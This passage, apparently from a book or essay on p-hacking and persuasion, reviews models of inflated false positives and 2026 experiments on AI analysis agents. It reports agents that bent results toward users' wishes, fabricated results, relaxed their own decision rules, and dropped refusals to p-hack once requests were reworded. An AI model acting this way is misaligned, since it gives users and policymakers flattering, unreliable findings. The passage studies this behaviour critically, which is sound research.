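One response is to demand stronger evidence. McCloskey and Michaillat (2020) calculated how much stronger it would have to be in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*. A *critical value* is the z-score a result must exceed to count as significant. Researchers react to a higher critical value by searching longer, so a correction based on how much they search today would be too weak.

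In the model, a researcher collects one sample after another, tests each, and stops at the first significant result or when a deadline arrives. The deadline might be the end of a grant or the loss of access to the data. Let $\gamma$ be the probability of completing a step before the deadline. If there is no effect, the researcher takes another step with probability $\gamma(1-\alpha)$, so the average number of steps is $1/[1-\gamma(1-\alpha)]$. The false-positive rate among reported studies is $\alpha$ times that number:

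$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}$$

McCloskey and Michaillat then solved for the stricter significance level $\alpha^*$ that brings this rate back to $\alpha$ after researchers have adjusted their search:

$$\alpha^*=\alpha\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\alpha\gamma}$$

The estimate of $\gamma$, roughly 0.8, comes from records of how many social-science and medical studies researchers had planned but never completed. This makes $\alpha^*$ about one-fifth of $\alpha$, so the critical value for a two-sided test at the 5% level rises from 1.96 to 2.57. The journal version, *Critical Values Robust to P-Hacking* (2026), keeps the one-fifth rule for the model calibrated to medical science.

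Faster analysis pushes $\gamma$ toward 1, and the formulas then give very different answers.

| Chance of completing another step (γ) | False-positive rate at the usual 0.05 threshold | Significance level needed for a true 5% | Critical value needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 21% | 0.01 | 2.6 |
| 0.99 | 84% | 0.0005 | 3.5 |
| 0.999 | 98% | 0.00005 | 4.0 |

McCloskey and Michaillat wrote that critical values should rise when technology, such as online surveys, makes p-hacking easier. The required critical value grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. An AI analyst that tries a specification every nine seconds, as in the runs by Miao and colleagues, would have a $\gamma$ very close to 1 under almost any deadline.

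The table probably overstates the correction needed for reanalyzing a single dataset, because the model assumes a fresh sample at every step. McCloskey and Michaillat proved that the correction still keeps false positives at or below the target when test results are positively correlated, as they usually are across specifications. In that case, the correction is stricter than necessary.

The correction does not account for lasting differences between specifications. When the researcher varies the specification, the proof assumes that each one tests its own null hypothesis and that all of these hypotheses are true. If a specification leaves out an important control, its null hypothesis may be false even though tutoring has no effect, and in that case its estimate will pass any critical value given enough data.

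### What a few favorable checks are worth

Journals often ask for *robustness checks*, additional specifications meant to show that a result does not depend on one choice. Sekeres, in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, models what happens when the author chooses which checks to show. Each test is favorable with probability $\alpha$ if the hypothesis is false and with a higher probability, $\beta$, if it is true. The author runs $n$ tests, and the editor publishes if the author can show a fixed number of favorable ones.

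Suppose a hypothesis has a 10% prior chance of being true, with $\alpha=0.05$, $\beta=0.8$ and a requirement of three favorable tests. The editor sees three favorable tests regardless of how many the author ran. If the author ran exactly three, and all were favorable, the hypothesis is 99.8% likely to be true. If the author ran 10 and at least three were favorable, the probability is 91%. It drops to 37% for 30 tests and 11% for 100, close to the 10% prior.

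Sekeres proved that if the required number of checks stays fixed, the probability always returns to the prior as $n$ grows. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) reaches the same limit for researchers who publish nothing until they find a significant result. Its exact formulas assume independent tests, but the limit holds for any search that eventually makes a false positive certain. A search through a finite list of highly correlated specifications may never reach that certainty.

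Sekeres proposes instead that the editor choose tests at random from a list fixed before anyone saw the results. In the example above, one favorable test chosen this way raises the probability from 10% to 64%, however many tests the author ran. This works only if the author could not shape the list to suit the results.

Requiring more checks would also work in principle. According to dyb's summary, Fishman and Sekeres compared an AI reproduction that took 14 minutes with a human reanalysis that took 40 hours, and concluded that testing had become about 172 times faster. To hold the share of false findings among accepted papers at 5%, a journal would now have to require about 7,000 checks instead of 50. Fishman and Sekeres meant this number to show that counting checks no longer makes sense. Their model also implies that requiring more disclosed checks always works better than tightening the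 significance threshold, which mostly leads to a longer search.

*The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the scope of a paper. An editor can reserve the most valuable review for papers of wide scope, and weaker researchers won't write such papers if the extra drafting takes more effort than the better review is worth to them. As drafting gets easier, wide scope becomes worthwhile for weaker researchers too, so scope no longer separates them from stronger ones.

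Searching for a significant result can sometimes reduce the bias in published estimates. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (Cai, Pernoud and Xu, 2026) distinguishes *fast* p-hacking, such as repeating a whole experiment, from *slow* p-hacking, which shifts a result through small changes. When journals favor significant results, published estimates are too large on average, and fast p-hacking always makes this worse. Slow p-hacking can reduce the bias if journals reject nearly everything insignificant, because it moves near misses just over the threshold, and these estimates are smaller than most of those that would otherwise be published.

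Cai and colleagues estimated that p-hacking may have removed as much as 54% of the bias in research on behavioral nudges, while adding 27% to the bias in research on development aid and growth. These figures describe bias in the average size of published effects, and p-hacking can reduce that average while still filling journals with false positives. The model also assumes that the cost of each new draw rises without limit. This assumption fits repeated experiments better than AI reanalysis, where the hundredth specification costs about as much as the first.

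### Correcting a p-value for the number of tries

A reader who knows that a reported p-value, $p$, is the smallest of $k$ independent ones can correct it with the formula for false positives:

$$p_{\text{corrected}}=1-(1-p)^k$$

When $p$ is small, this is close to $k\times p$, the *Bonferroni correction*. The tutoring result had a p-value of about 0.02. The corrected value is 0.18 if that result was the best of 10 tries and 0.87 if it was the best of 100.

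The formula overstates the probability of a chance result when specifications are correlated. With $\rho$ at 0.9, the best of 100 tries would reach a p-value of 0.02 by chance only about 11% of the time. Readers therefore need to know how many specifications were tried and how similar they were. The count is also not enough if each result influenced what the analyst tried next.

Without $k$, the reader cannot tell which of 0.02, 0.18 and 0.87 applies, because the published number is the same in each case. The reader can only ask how many tries it would take to undermine the result. A p-value of 0.02 stays below 0.05 after correction for two independent tries, but not for three. A p-value of 0.0001 stays below 0.05 even after correction for 512. Running 512 specifications once took years of work, but at the price Miao and colleagues paid, it costs about $9.

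## How a user's wishes steer an AI analyst

People often reveal which answer they want when they ask an AI analyst a question. The head of the school district might mention believing that tutoring works, ask for evidence that it does before a budget hearing, or tell the analyst to find a specification in which it does. These remarks don't change the data, so an analyst that followed only the evidence would reach the same conclusion in all three cases.

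In 2026, five groups of researchers each held the data and the question fixed and varied what the user seemed to believe or want, to test whether an AI analyst's conclusions would change. Explicit instructions to find support for a claim often changed the conclusion dramatically. A user's stated belief had a clear effect in one experiment and little or no effect in two others.

### Telling an agent to find support

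Bertran and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 4,946 runs on three datasets. The first was the soccer data that 29 human teams had analyzed. The second came from a randomized trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and the agents used it to test whether programming tasks take longer with AI assistance. The third was a long-running survey of American voters, and the agents used it to test whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their declared ideology more closely. Every agent had a fixed quantity to estimate, such as the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card.

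Each agent ran on one of four models and took one of five attitudes to the hypothesis. One attitude was neutral, and two were only expectations, either that the hypothesis was probably false or that it was true. The other two were instructions to look for support, one more forceful than the other. Between the skeptical attitude and the more forceful instruction, the share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported rose by 34 percentage points in the voter survey and 66 points in the programming trial, and the increase for soccer fell in between. All four models showed the same trend. The instructions caused most of the increase, and the two expectations made only a modest difference.

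Some of this support came from bad analysis. Bertran and colleagues had a separate AI auditor read the full transcript of every run, because in pilot runs some agents had invented results and others had repeated published findings from memory. The auditor passed 3,303 runs, and the table shows the share it rejected.

| Model | Neutral | Expects the hypothesis to be true | Told to seek support | Told more forcefully |
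|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 3% | 41% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 21% | 39% | 32% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19% | 17% | 33% | 57% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 31% | 82% | 84% |

Agents told to seek support searched through specifications and overstated their findings far more often than other agents, and the auditor caught many of them. Removing the runs it rejected narrowed but did not eliminate the differences between attitudes. The auditor also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may have been lenient toward analyses by the same model.

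The programming trial had the largest swing of the three, even though a randomized trial leaves an analyst fewer choices than a survey does. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the swings differed because the underlying effects differed in strength. Removing the runs that the audit rejected reduced support for the hypothesis most in the trial, so agents working on it may also have had to use bad methods more often to get the result they were told to find. A reviewer with the transcript can catch those methods.

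Agents sometimes refuse to p-hack. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn, Persano and colleagues (2026) ran agents 640 times on data from four published studies that had found no clear effect, and some rewording of the request overcame the refusals. Miao and colleagues, summarizing this work and that of Bertran and colleagues, note that explicit requests inflated the agents' estimates, while hinting at a direction moved them only modestly. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would respond if the user asked differently.

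### When the verdict changes and the estimates do not

An instruction can take effect even after the agent has computed its estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this in their experiment on immigration and social policy, with Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.5. They ran each agent 20 times neutrally and 20 times with an instruction to favor the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support.

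| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, told to favor | Codex, neutral | Codex, told to favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that declared the hypothesis supported | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Estimates that significantly favored it | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |

Claude Code's share of supportive verdicts rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates barely changed. Someone who looked only at the estimates would conclude that the instruction had almost no effect.

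Neutral Claude Code runs produced 53 estimates on average, about ten of which significantly favored the hypothesis. An agent inclined to declare support can emphasize those ten and explain away the rest without changing the distribution of all 53.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule specifies what will count as support, for example that at least four of six outcomes must show a significant negative effect. Eleven of Claude Code's 20 neutral plans contained an explicit rule, compared with eight of the 20 written under the instruction. Conclusions that cited a rule from the plan fell from ten to two. Claude Code declared support in at least ten of the 12 instructed runs that had no rule.

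But missing rules cannot be the whole explanation. The AI declared support in 18 instructed runs, and only 12 instructed runs lacked a rule, so it must have declared support in at least six of the eight that had one. It did so in none of the 11 neutral runs with a rule. In some instructed runs the AI may have written rules that were easier to satisfy, and in others it did not follow its rule. It openly relaxed its standards in three. In one of these, the test that its main specification called for was not significant, and the AI instead counted how many estimates pointed in the right direction.

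Codex's verdicts shifted much less, although 20 runs per condition are too few to show that they did not shift at all. Supportive verdicts rose from three to five, which is compatible with anything from a modest fall to a rise of about 35 percentage points. The share of Codex's estimates that significantly contradicted the hypothesis dropped from 15.8% to 5.0%. Steering would produce such a drop, and the uncertainty is large enough that it could also be chance, but Alizadeh and colleagues take it as a sign that the instruction did not steer Codex's choice of specifications.

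People can also draw conclusions that don't match their estimates. Breznau and colleagues recruited 73 teams to study the same question, and the share of results supporting the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions. No one has given human teams an instruction like the one Claude Code received, so it is unclear whether their conclusions would have changed as much.

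### A stated wish and a known right answer

With real data, nobody can be certain which conclusion is correct. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) avoided this problem by simulating monthly prices from 2014 to 2018 for six departments in 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. By design, the mergers eventually raised prices by 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in the emergency room, and had no effect in the other three departments.

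The average effect across all six departments was 4.17% by the end of the period. The increases built up gradually, some taking two years, so a sound analysis that averages all the months after the merger gives only about 2%. To get closer to 4.17%, an agent has to notice both the delay and the differences between departments.

In the three versions of the prompt, the user asked neutrally what effect mergers had, wanted to show that they raised prices, or wanted to show that they did not. Allen and Peterson tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, usually 30 times per version. They then repeated the experiment with the same numbers relabeled as store revenue, for a total of 2,160 responses. They had another model extract the conclusion from each response, without telling it which model had written the response or what the user had wanted.

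Among the models that did best on the neutral question, estimates generally rose when the user wanted to find higher prices, and fell toward zero when the user wanted to find no increase. The drop was especially large for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, which were among the newest. The pattern was similar in the relabeled data. Because the true effect is known, the shift toward zero is an error rather than a reasonable difference of opinion.

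Few analyses allowed for the gradual build-up of the price increases. Most of those that did came from leading models whose user wanted to show an increase. Doing so is correct, and it also makes the estimate larger. These models could evidently do the better analysis, but did it mainly when it helped the user's case.

Part of the measured shift may come from how the models described their results. Allen and Peterson recorded a conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero. Suppose a model computes the same 1.8% estimate for two users, but calls it a price increase for a neutral user and no effect for a user who wants none. The recorded estimate would fall from 1.8% to zero even though the computed estimate had not changed. Claude Code's verdicts on immigration changed in much the same way, so the simulation does not show how much of the shift came from the analysis and how much came only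 from the stated conclusion.

### Stating only a belief

Miao and colleagues applied even less pressure. They gave each agent a belief about the subject and asked for a rigorous analysis, without requesting a particular result. The agents studied whether immigration affects support for welfare programs, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question, 20 agents received one belief and 20 received the opposite one. Each agent ran the ten-round search described earlier and chose one of 100 specifications to report. Miao and colleagues counted only the 137 of 160 reports that passed a methodological review.

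On the immigration question, the agents estimated the change in support for government welfare when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. Agents with pro-immigration beliefs gave estimates that averaged 2.0 percentage points higher than those of agents with anti-immigration beliefs. Among 42 human teams that had analyzed the same data, the gap was 2.8 points. On the other three questions, the agents' results also differed in line with their beliefs.

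The comparison with human teams is only approximate. Miao and colleagues classified a team as anti-immigration if it strongly expected immigration to reduce support for welfare, but a person can expect that without opposing immigration. Researchers also disagree about how much beliefs mattered in the human study. A later reanalysis, *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026), linked researchers' views on immigration to their specifications and conclusions, which the original study did not.

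The opposed agents differed even more in how certain their results appeared. The average z-scores of the two groups were 5.7 apart, compared with 0.6 for the human teams. A reader comparing reports from the two sides would see a much sharper disagreement than the estimates alone suggest, with one side apparently finding strong evidence and the other not.

### Exploration and the final choice

A gap between two groups of agents could arise because they try different specifications, or because they try similar ones and report different results. Miao and colleagues had a log of every specification, so they could measure both. Let $G_k$ be the difference between the two groups' average estimates in round $k$, and $G_{\text{final}}$ the difference between the results they reported. Then

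$$G_{\text{final}}=G_1+(G_{10}-G_1)+(G_{\text{final}}-G_{10})$$

In the first round, $G_1$ was close to zero for all four questions, so agents with opposite beliefs began with nearly the same results. The next term, $G_{10}-G_1$, measures exploration, or how much the groups' results diverged as they tried new specifications. The last term measures the effect of the final choice. Both contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

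The division is approximate because an agent could report a specification from any round. If the agent found its most agreeable result in round four and reported it, the formula would attribute that result to the final choice, even though the agent had found it through exploration.

Immigration can be measured by the share of residents born abroad or by the flow of new arrivals, and neither measure is wrong. In the logs, specifications that used the share mostly gave negative estimates, while those that used the flow tended to give positive ones. Agents with pro-immigration beliefs had 2.2 times the odds of using flows. More generally, the agents tended to favor choices that produced results that fit their beliefs.

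The AI agents also scrutinized unwelcome results more closely. An anti-immigration agent and a pro-immigration agent ran nearly the same simple regression, and both got small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent took them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent objected that differences between countries might be distorting the estimates, and planned to compare each country with itself over time. Many statisticians would raise the same objection, but raising it only when the result is disappointing introduces bias.

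Miao and colleagues then repeated the immigration experiment after shuffling the immigration figures among roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year, which broke any real link between immigration and attitudes to welfare. Agents with opposite beliefs still reported estimates 0.8 percentage points apart. With no real effect to find, the gap must have come from how the agents searched for and chose results.

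Both groups had the same data, so the evidence cannot explain any of the original gap between them, including the other 1.2 points. The gap was probably larger on the real data because results varied more across specifications there. Shuffling the figures removes lasting differences between measures of immigration, which leaves an agent with less to choose from.

A belief steered the agents considerably less than a deliberate search for the most extreme result would have. The middle 95% of all their estimates on the real data spanned about 4 percentage points. If the estimates followed a bell curve, two opposed agents that each picked the best of 100 for its own side would end up about 5 points apart, but the gap was 2 points.

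### Why the experiments on beliefs disagree

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested a stated belief on the same immigration question and found almost no effect on the results. An anti-immigration belief raised the number of supportive verdicts from two to five out of 20 for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, and the average estimate hardly changed for either. The agents did change their methods, but in different ways, and the changes did not favor the belief. For example, Claude Code included more countries, while Codex more often adjusted for fixed differences between countries and years.

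In the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, agents produced similar p-values whether they expected the hypothesis to be true, expected it to be false, or were neutral. The three experiments differed in several ways that might explain their conflicting results.

| | Miao and colleagues | Bertran and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 100 specifications over ten rounds | No set number, up to 60 minutes | No set number; neutral runs averaged 53 (Claude Code) or 18 (Codex) |
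| What the researchers measured | The one estimate the agent chose | The agent's main result and verdict | All estimates in the run, and the verdict |
| Models | Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4 as a check | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models | Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |
| Estimand | Open, but fixed in one check | Fixed | Open |
| Comparison | Two opposite beliefs | Two opposite expectations and a neutral attitude | One belief and a neutral request |
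| Effect of the belief | Clear | Modest | None detected |

Of the possible reasons the studies' results differ, whether they fixed the estimand is the easiest to rule out. Bertran and colleagues fixed it, which limited the agent's freedom and might account for the weak effect they found. But when Miao and colleagues fixed both the measure of immigration and the measure of welfare support, agents with opposite beliefs still reported different results. Alizadeh and colleagues left the estimand open and found no effect.

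Differences between models could matter more. Miao and colleagues found a similar gap with Codex running GPT-5.4, so the result does not depend on a single developer's model. Alizadeh and colleagues used later models from the same two developers, which may be better at keeping a user's opinion out of the analysis. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so comparing them cannot confirm this.

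The structure of the search is the most convincing explanation. In the first round of the experiment by Miao and colleagues, the agents' beliefs had almost no effect, and an experiment that stopped there would have matched the other two. The effect grew as the agents looked at their results and chose what to try next. Miao and colleagues also reminded the agents of their beliefs in every round, so the beliefs could influence the search repeatedly.

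Having to report one result then widened the gap. When an agent must choose a single estimate from 100, a belief can affect its choice between two that seem equally sound. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, so an agent's preference for one of them would not have shown up in the average. It could have shown up in the verdict, but the agents did not have to base the verdict on a single specification.

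The conflict may also be smaller than it appears. Miao and colleagues compared agents with opposite beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none, which should produce a smaller gap. Each condition had only 20 runs, so the increase in Claude Code's supportive verdicts from two to five is compatible with no effect or with a rise of nearly 40 percentage points.

None of the three groups varied the number of rounds separately from the requirement to choose one result, so the experiments cannot show how much each contributed. They do suggest that mentioning a belief poses little risk when the agent runs a few specifications and reports them all, and more risk when the user asks the agent to keep refining the analysis and then pick the best version.

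A user can also convey an expectation without stating a belief, for example by attaching an earlier paper on the subject. In a study of how well Claude Code and Codex reproduce published findings, Alizadeh reports that giving the agents the original paper modestly improved their performance overall but biased them on tasks where reproduction was impossible.

### Are abler models easier to sway?

Allen and Peterson argue that the models best at finding the right answer are often the easiest to push away from it. They suggest several reasons. A more capable model sees more defensible ways to analyze the data, so it has more ways to reach a desired result. It may also be better at working out what the user hopes to hear. And developers train models partly on human ratings, which can reward answers that people like. But more capable models could also plausibly be harder to sway, since they should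 be better at recognizing that the user's hopes are irrelevant.

To test this, Allen and Peterson measured a model's accuracy by how far its neutral estimates were from the truth. They measured its susceptibility by how much its estimates fell when the user wanted to show no price increase. For department $d$, let $N_d$ be the model's average estimate for a neutral user and $P_d$ its average for a user who wants no effect. The shift is

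$$\text{shift}_d=\frac{N_d-P_d}{N_d}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Averaged over the six departments, a shift of 0 means that the model was perfectly stable, and a shift of 1 typically means that its estimates fell to zero. The most accurate of the 14 models tended to have the largest shifts, and newer models tended to be both more accurate and less stable.

This measure can make inaccurate models look stable. Suppose one model estimates a 2% effect for a neutral user and 0% under pressure. Its estimate moves by 2 percentage points, and its shift is 1. Another model estimates 20% for a neutral user, which is far too high, and 10% under pressure. Its estimate moves by 10 points, but its shift is only 0.5, so it scores as more stable.

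Dividing by the neutral estimate can also inflate shifts in the three departments where mergers had no effect. An accurate model's neutral estimate there should be close to zero, so even a trivial change can produce a large shift. If the estimate goes from 0.1% to −0.1%, the shift is 2, and it counts as much in the average as a shift in cardiology or maternity. A model that wrongly applies the same 4% to every department avoids this inflation because its neutral estimates are not close to zero.

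Allen and Peterson also scored each analysis from 0 to 9 for its methods and its results. The most accurate models lost the most points under pressure, which supports Allen and Peterson's argument without relying on their formula. But a model that starts with a low score has fewer points to lose, just as a model that finds no effect for a neutral user has no finding to abandon under pressure. Some of the apparent trade-off between ability and stability would therefore arise even if every model were equally likely to yield to a user's wishes.

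Repeating the experiment with store revenue shows that the models were not reacting to something about hospitals. But the numbers had the same structure and hidden effects, so a different kind of dataset could rank the models differently.

Other experiments give mixed evidence. In the audit by Bertran and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rejection rate on neutral runs, but this rose from 5% to 48% under the most forceful instruction. That fits the idea that a capable model can be easy to corrupt. However, Qwen3 Coder, which had one of the highest rejection rates on neutral runs, had an even higher rate than Claude under pressure, at 84%.

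Alizadeh and colleagues provide the most useful comparison. They tested two models that were among the leading ones at the time and newer than all 14 that Allen and Peterson tested. On balance, the instruction to favor the hypothesis changed 16 of Claude Code's 20 verdicts but only two of Codex's. If ability alone made models easy to sway, two such capable models should not have differed so much. Training and the software around the model probably matter as well.

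Highly capable models can clearly still be swayed by a user's wishes, but the evidence that ability makes them *more* susceptible is weak. None of the five experiments covers the newer models that both developers have since released. A better test would measure shifts in percentage points instead of proportions and compare successive models from the same developer, to better separate the effects of ability from those of training.

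## Why readers do not discount a result chosen to persuade

A selected analysis misleads only readers who take it at face value. In experiments, many people fail to discount for missing evidence, even under the conditions in which economists argue that they should. The well-known argument is that readers who know an author wants to impress them can treat anything the author leaves out as bad news, so the author gains nothing by leaving it out. The conditions for this argument rarely hold for readers of a data analysis.

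### When silence is bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. In one model in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers expect any product information that a salesman withholds to be unfavorable. To see why, suppose an independent tester grades tutoring companies from 1 to 10, with every grade equally likely. A company can publish its grade or withhold it, but cannot fake it.

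1. If every company kept quiet, parents would assume the average grade, 5.5. Companies with grades of 6 or more would do better by publishing.
2. Parents would then know that a quiet company has a grade between 1 and 5, and would assume 3. Companies with a 4 or a 5 would publish too.
3. Quiet companies would now average 2, so those with a 3 would publish, and after them those with a 2.
4. Only companies with a 1 would have nothing to gain from publishing, so silence would reveal the worst grade.

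Economists call this process *unraveling*. It depends on several assumptions:

- Parents know that the company has a grade, and that it has only one.
- The company can prove its grade at no cost.
- Parents know that the company wants to look good.
- Parents think about what silence implies.

An author who reports one specification of the tutoring data can often meet the conditions about proof and cost by sharing the code, and readers can often guess which result the author hoped for. But readers don't know how many specifications the author ran, so they can't tell whether results were left out or infer anything from the omission.

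Even mild uncertainty of this kind stops the unraveling. Suppose grades now run evenly from 0 to 100, and a company has a grade only with probability $q$. A company with a poor grade can pass for one that was never tested. It keeps quiet if its grade is below some level $t$, which must equal the grade that parents assume when they hear nothing:

$$t=\frac{(1-q)\times 50+q\times\frac{t}{100}\times\frac{t}{2}}{(1-q)+q\times\frac{t}{100}}$$

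If $q$ is 0.75, $t$ is about 33, so companies hide the worst third of the grades. Even if $q$ is 0.99, they hide grades below 9.

Unraveling starts with whoever has the best news to prove. In data analysis, that is the honest author who ran a single specification, chosen in advance. This author is in the worst position to prove it, because an author can easily show an analysis but not that there were no others.

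A perfectly rational reader would therefore have to guess how many tests the author ran. Suppose tutoring has a 50% prior chance of working, and a single test is significant 80% of the time if it works and 5% of the time if it does not. A significant result then raises the probability to 94% if the author ran one test, but leaves it at about 50% if the author ran 100 independent tests. Readers who cannot tell these two kinds of author apart, and think both are equally common, should put the probability at 63%. That is correct on average, but much too low for the honest author who ran one test and too high for the one who ran 100. If nine in ten authors run 100 tests, the figure falls to 52%, so even an honest author's result barely changes what readers believe.

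### Committing before the result is known

In another branch of the theory, the persuader can choose how to gather evidence but cannot hide the results. The main example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict a defendant who has a 30% chance of being guilty. The judge wants to make the right decision, so convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, the judge knows how the investigation works, and the prosecutor must report the findings.

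The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and sometimes incriminates an innocent one. If it incriminates the innocent with probability $x$, the judge will convict on an incriminating report as long as

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7x}\ge 0.5$$

The largest $x$ that satisfies this is 3/7. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, though only 30% are guilty. Kamenica and Gentzkow explain that Bayes's rule fixes only the average of the judge's beliefs. That average is still 30%, because the judge is 50% sure of guilt in 60% of cases and certain of innocence in the rest.

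The judge is right to take an incriminating report as exactly a 50% chance of guilt, and decides correctly in 70% of cases, the same as by acquitting everyone. But suppose the prosecutor could secretly repeat the investigation until it incriminated the defendant. Every defendant would eventually get an incriminating report, so the report would give no information about guilt. A judge who still took it to mean a 50% chance would convict everyone, including the 70% who are innocent.

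Frechette (2017) sorts models of persuasion by whether the audience can verify a message and whether the sender commits in advance to a rule for what to send. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume full commitment, while Grossman and Milgrom assume verifiable messages and no commitment. An author who selects which data analysis to report has made no commitment either, and the reader can verify only the part the author chose to show.

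### An interpretation made to fit the data

Readers can be misled even when nothing is hidden from them. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) describes a persuader who offers an interpretation of data that the audience can also see. The audience compares that interpretation with its own and adopts whichever makes the data more probable.

Their example is an investor deciding whether to back an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. In truth, the same unknown success rate applies to all five, and before seeing any results the investor considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. For $s$ successes and $f$ failures in a particular order, the probability of the data and the forecast for the next startup are

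$$\frac{s!\,f!}{(s+f+1)!}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

The persuader, who wants the investor to invest, proposes that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups matter. The probability of the data is then the probability of two failures times the probability of three successes.

| Interpretation | Probability of the five outcomes | Forecast for the sixth startup |
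|---|---|---|
| One success rate throughout (true) | 1.7% | 57% |
| A new success rate after the second startup | 8.3% | 80% |

The false interpretation fits five times as well as the true one, so the investor adopts it. It fits so well because the persuader saw the outcomes first and put the change where the failures stopped. An investor who allowed for this might consider a change equally likely after any of the first four startups and average the four fits. The average is 3.8%, which is 2.3 times the fit of the true interpretation.

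Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that audiences don't discount a result for having been chosen to persuade. They point out that even social scientists have trouble appreciating the dangers of data mining. A longer record also helps the persuader in this example, because it offers more points at which the persuader can say the change happened.

A persuader can exaggerate only so far, because people reject a claim that explains the data worse than their own view does. Suppose an investor believes that 20% of mutual funds are good, and that high returns last year are 75% likely for a good fund and 25% likely for a bad one. The investor then expects 35% of funds to have high returns, and seeing them raises the probability that a fund is good to 43%. If a broker claims that every good fund has high returns and no bad fund does, only 20% of funds should have them. This explains the data worse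 than the investor's own view, so the investor rejects it. If the broker instead concedes that almost 19% of bad funds also have high returns, the claim fits the data as well as the investor's view and raises the probability that the fund is good to 57%.

A persuader can also choose which variables the audience hears about. In *Causal Persuasion* (2026), the audience starts out unaware of any variables, and the persuader discloses a few of them along with a story about what causes what. A naive audience accepts any story that the disclosed data do not contradict. A sophisticated one accepts it only if the data rule out every alternative, including that the supposed effect is really the cause. In the tutoring example, a naive reader who sees that tutored pupils score higher would accept that tutoring raises scores, while a sophisticated reader would first want evidence that better pupils were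 not more likely to sign up.

### What competition does and does not repair

If one persuader hides evidence, a rival with the opposite interest has a reason to reveal it. In disclosure models, this competition often moves the audience toward the truth. A rival could have the same effect by running the specifications that an author left out.

Competition between interpretations is less helpful. Suppose a second persuader wants the investor to stay away, and the investor is willing to consider any interpretation. Schwartzstein and Sunderam proved that the investor ends up with a forecast of 50%, the same as before seeing any startups. Each side can beat a bold story with one that fits the outcomes better. The best-fitting story is that these outcomes were inevitable however good the entrepreneur was, in which case they carry no information. Competition therefore protects the investor from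 the optimist's exaggeration, but it also leads the investor to disregard the modest evidence that justified 57%.

An honest adviser may not help. If the adviser insists on the true interpretation, the persuader can still talk an investor with a fully open mind into a forecast of 99%, because the truth fits these data poorly. If the adviser is willing to tell a false story that leads to the right forecast, that story can fit the data 29 times better than the truth, and the persuader can then raise the forecast only to 76%. A scientist who admits that some of the variation is noise is similarly at a disadvantage against someone who can explain all of it.

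These results assume an audience that judges interpretations only by how well they fit the data and cannot come up with its own. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also considered less naive audiences, such as ones warier of persuaders with something to gain, and their main conclusions still held.

### Do people allow for missing evidence?

*Selection neglect* means judging evidence without allowing for what was left out. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested for it in an experiment where the correct answer was unusually easy to find. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, adding others only if there were fewer than three.

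In one round, participants who had guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. They knew that two numbers were missing and that both must be below 100, so each was 70 on average. Filling in 70 twice gives an estimate of 110, which was also the true average in this round. The median answer was 120, halfway between the correct estimate and the average of the visible numbers. A control group received the same information with the two 70s shown on screen, and its median answer was 110.

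Across all eight rounds, the answers of the 74 participants who had to infer the missing numbers were, on average, roughly halfway between the correct answer and the naive one. Many participants either allowed for the missing numbers correctly or ignored them entirely, and few were consistently in between. Letting another group practice on six rounds with feedback did not reduce the neglect.

Enke also tested why people ignored the missing numbers. Neglect increased when he made the visible numbers harder to average but kept the missing ones just as easy to infer. It fell by about half when he added an on-screen reminder to think about the numbers not shown. Both results suggest that the missing numbers often did not come to mind. A reminder would have done little if people had thought of them but found the correction too difficult. Someone reading a statistical report has far more to keep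 track of than six numbers, so the missing analyses are even less likely to come to mind.

People also fail to infer that withheld information is unfavorable, as unraveling requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple disclosure game in which senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what they had not been told, at least without repeated feedback. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would react, so they had good reason to withhold unfavorable information.

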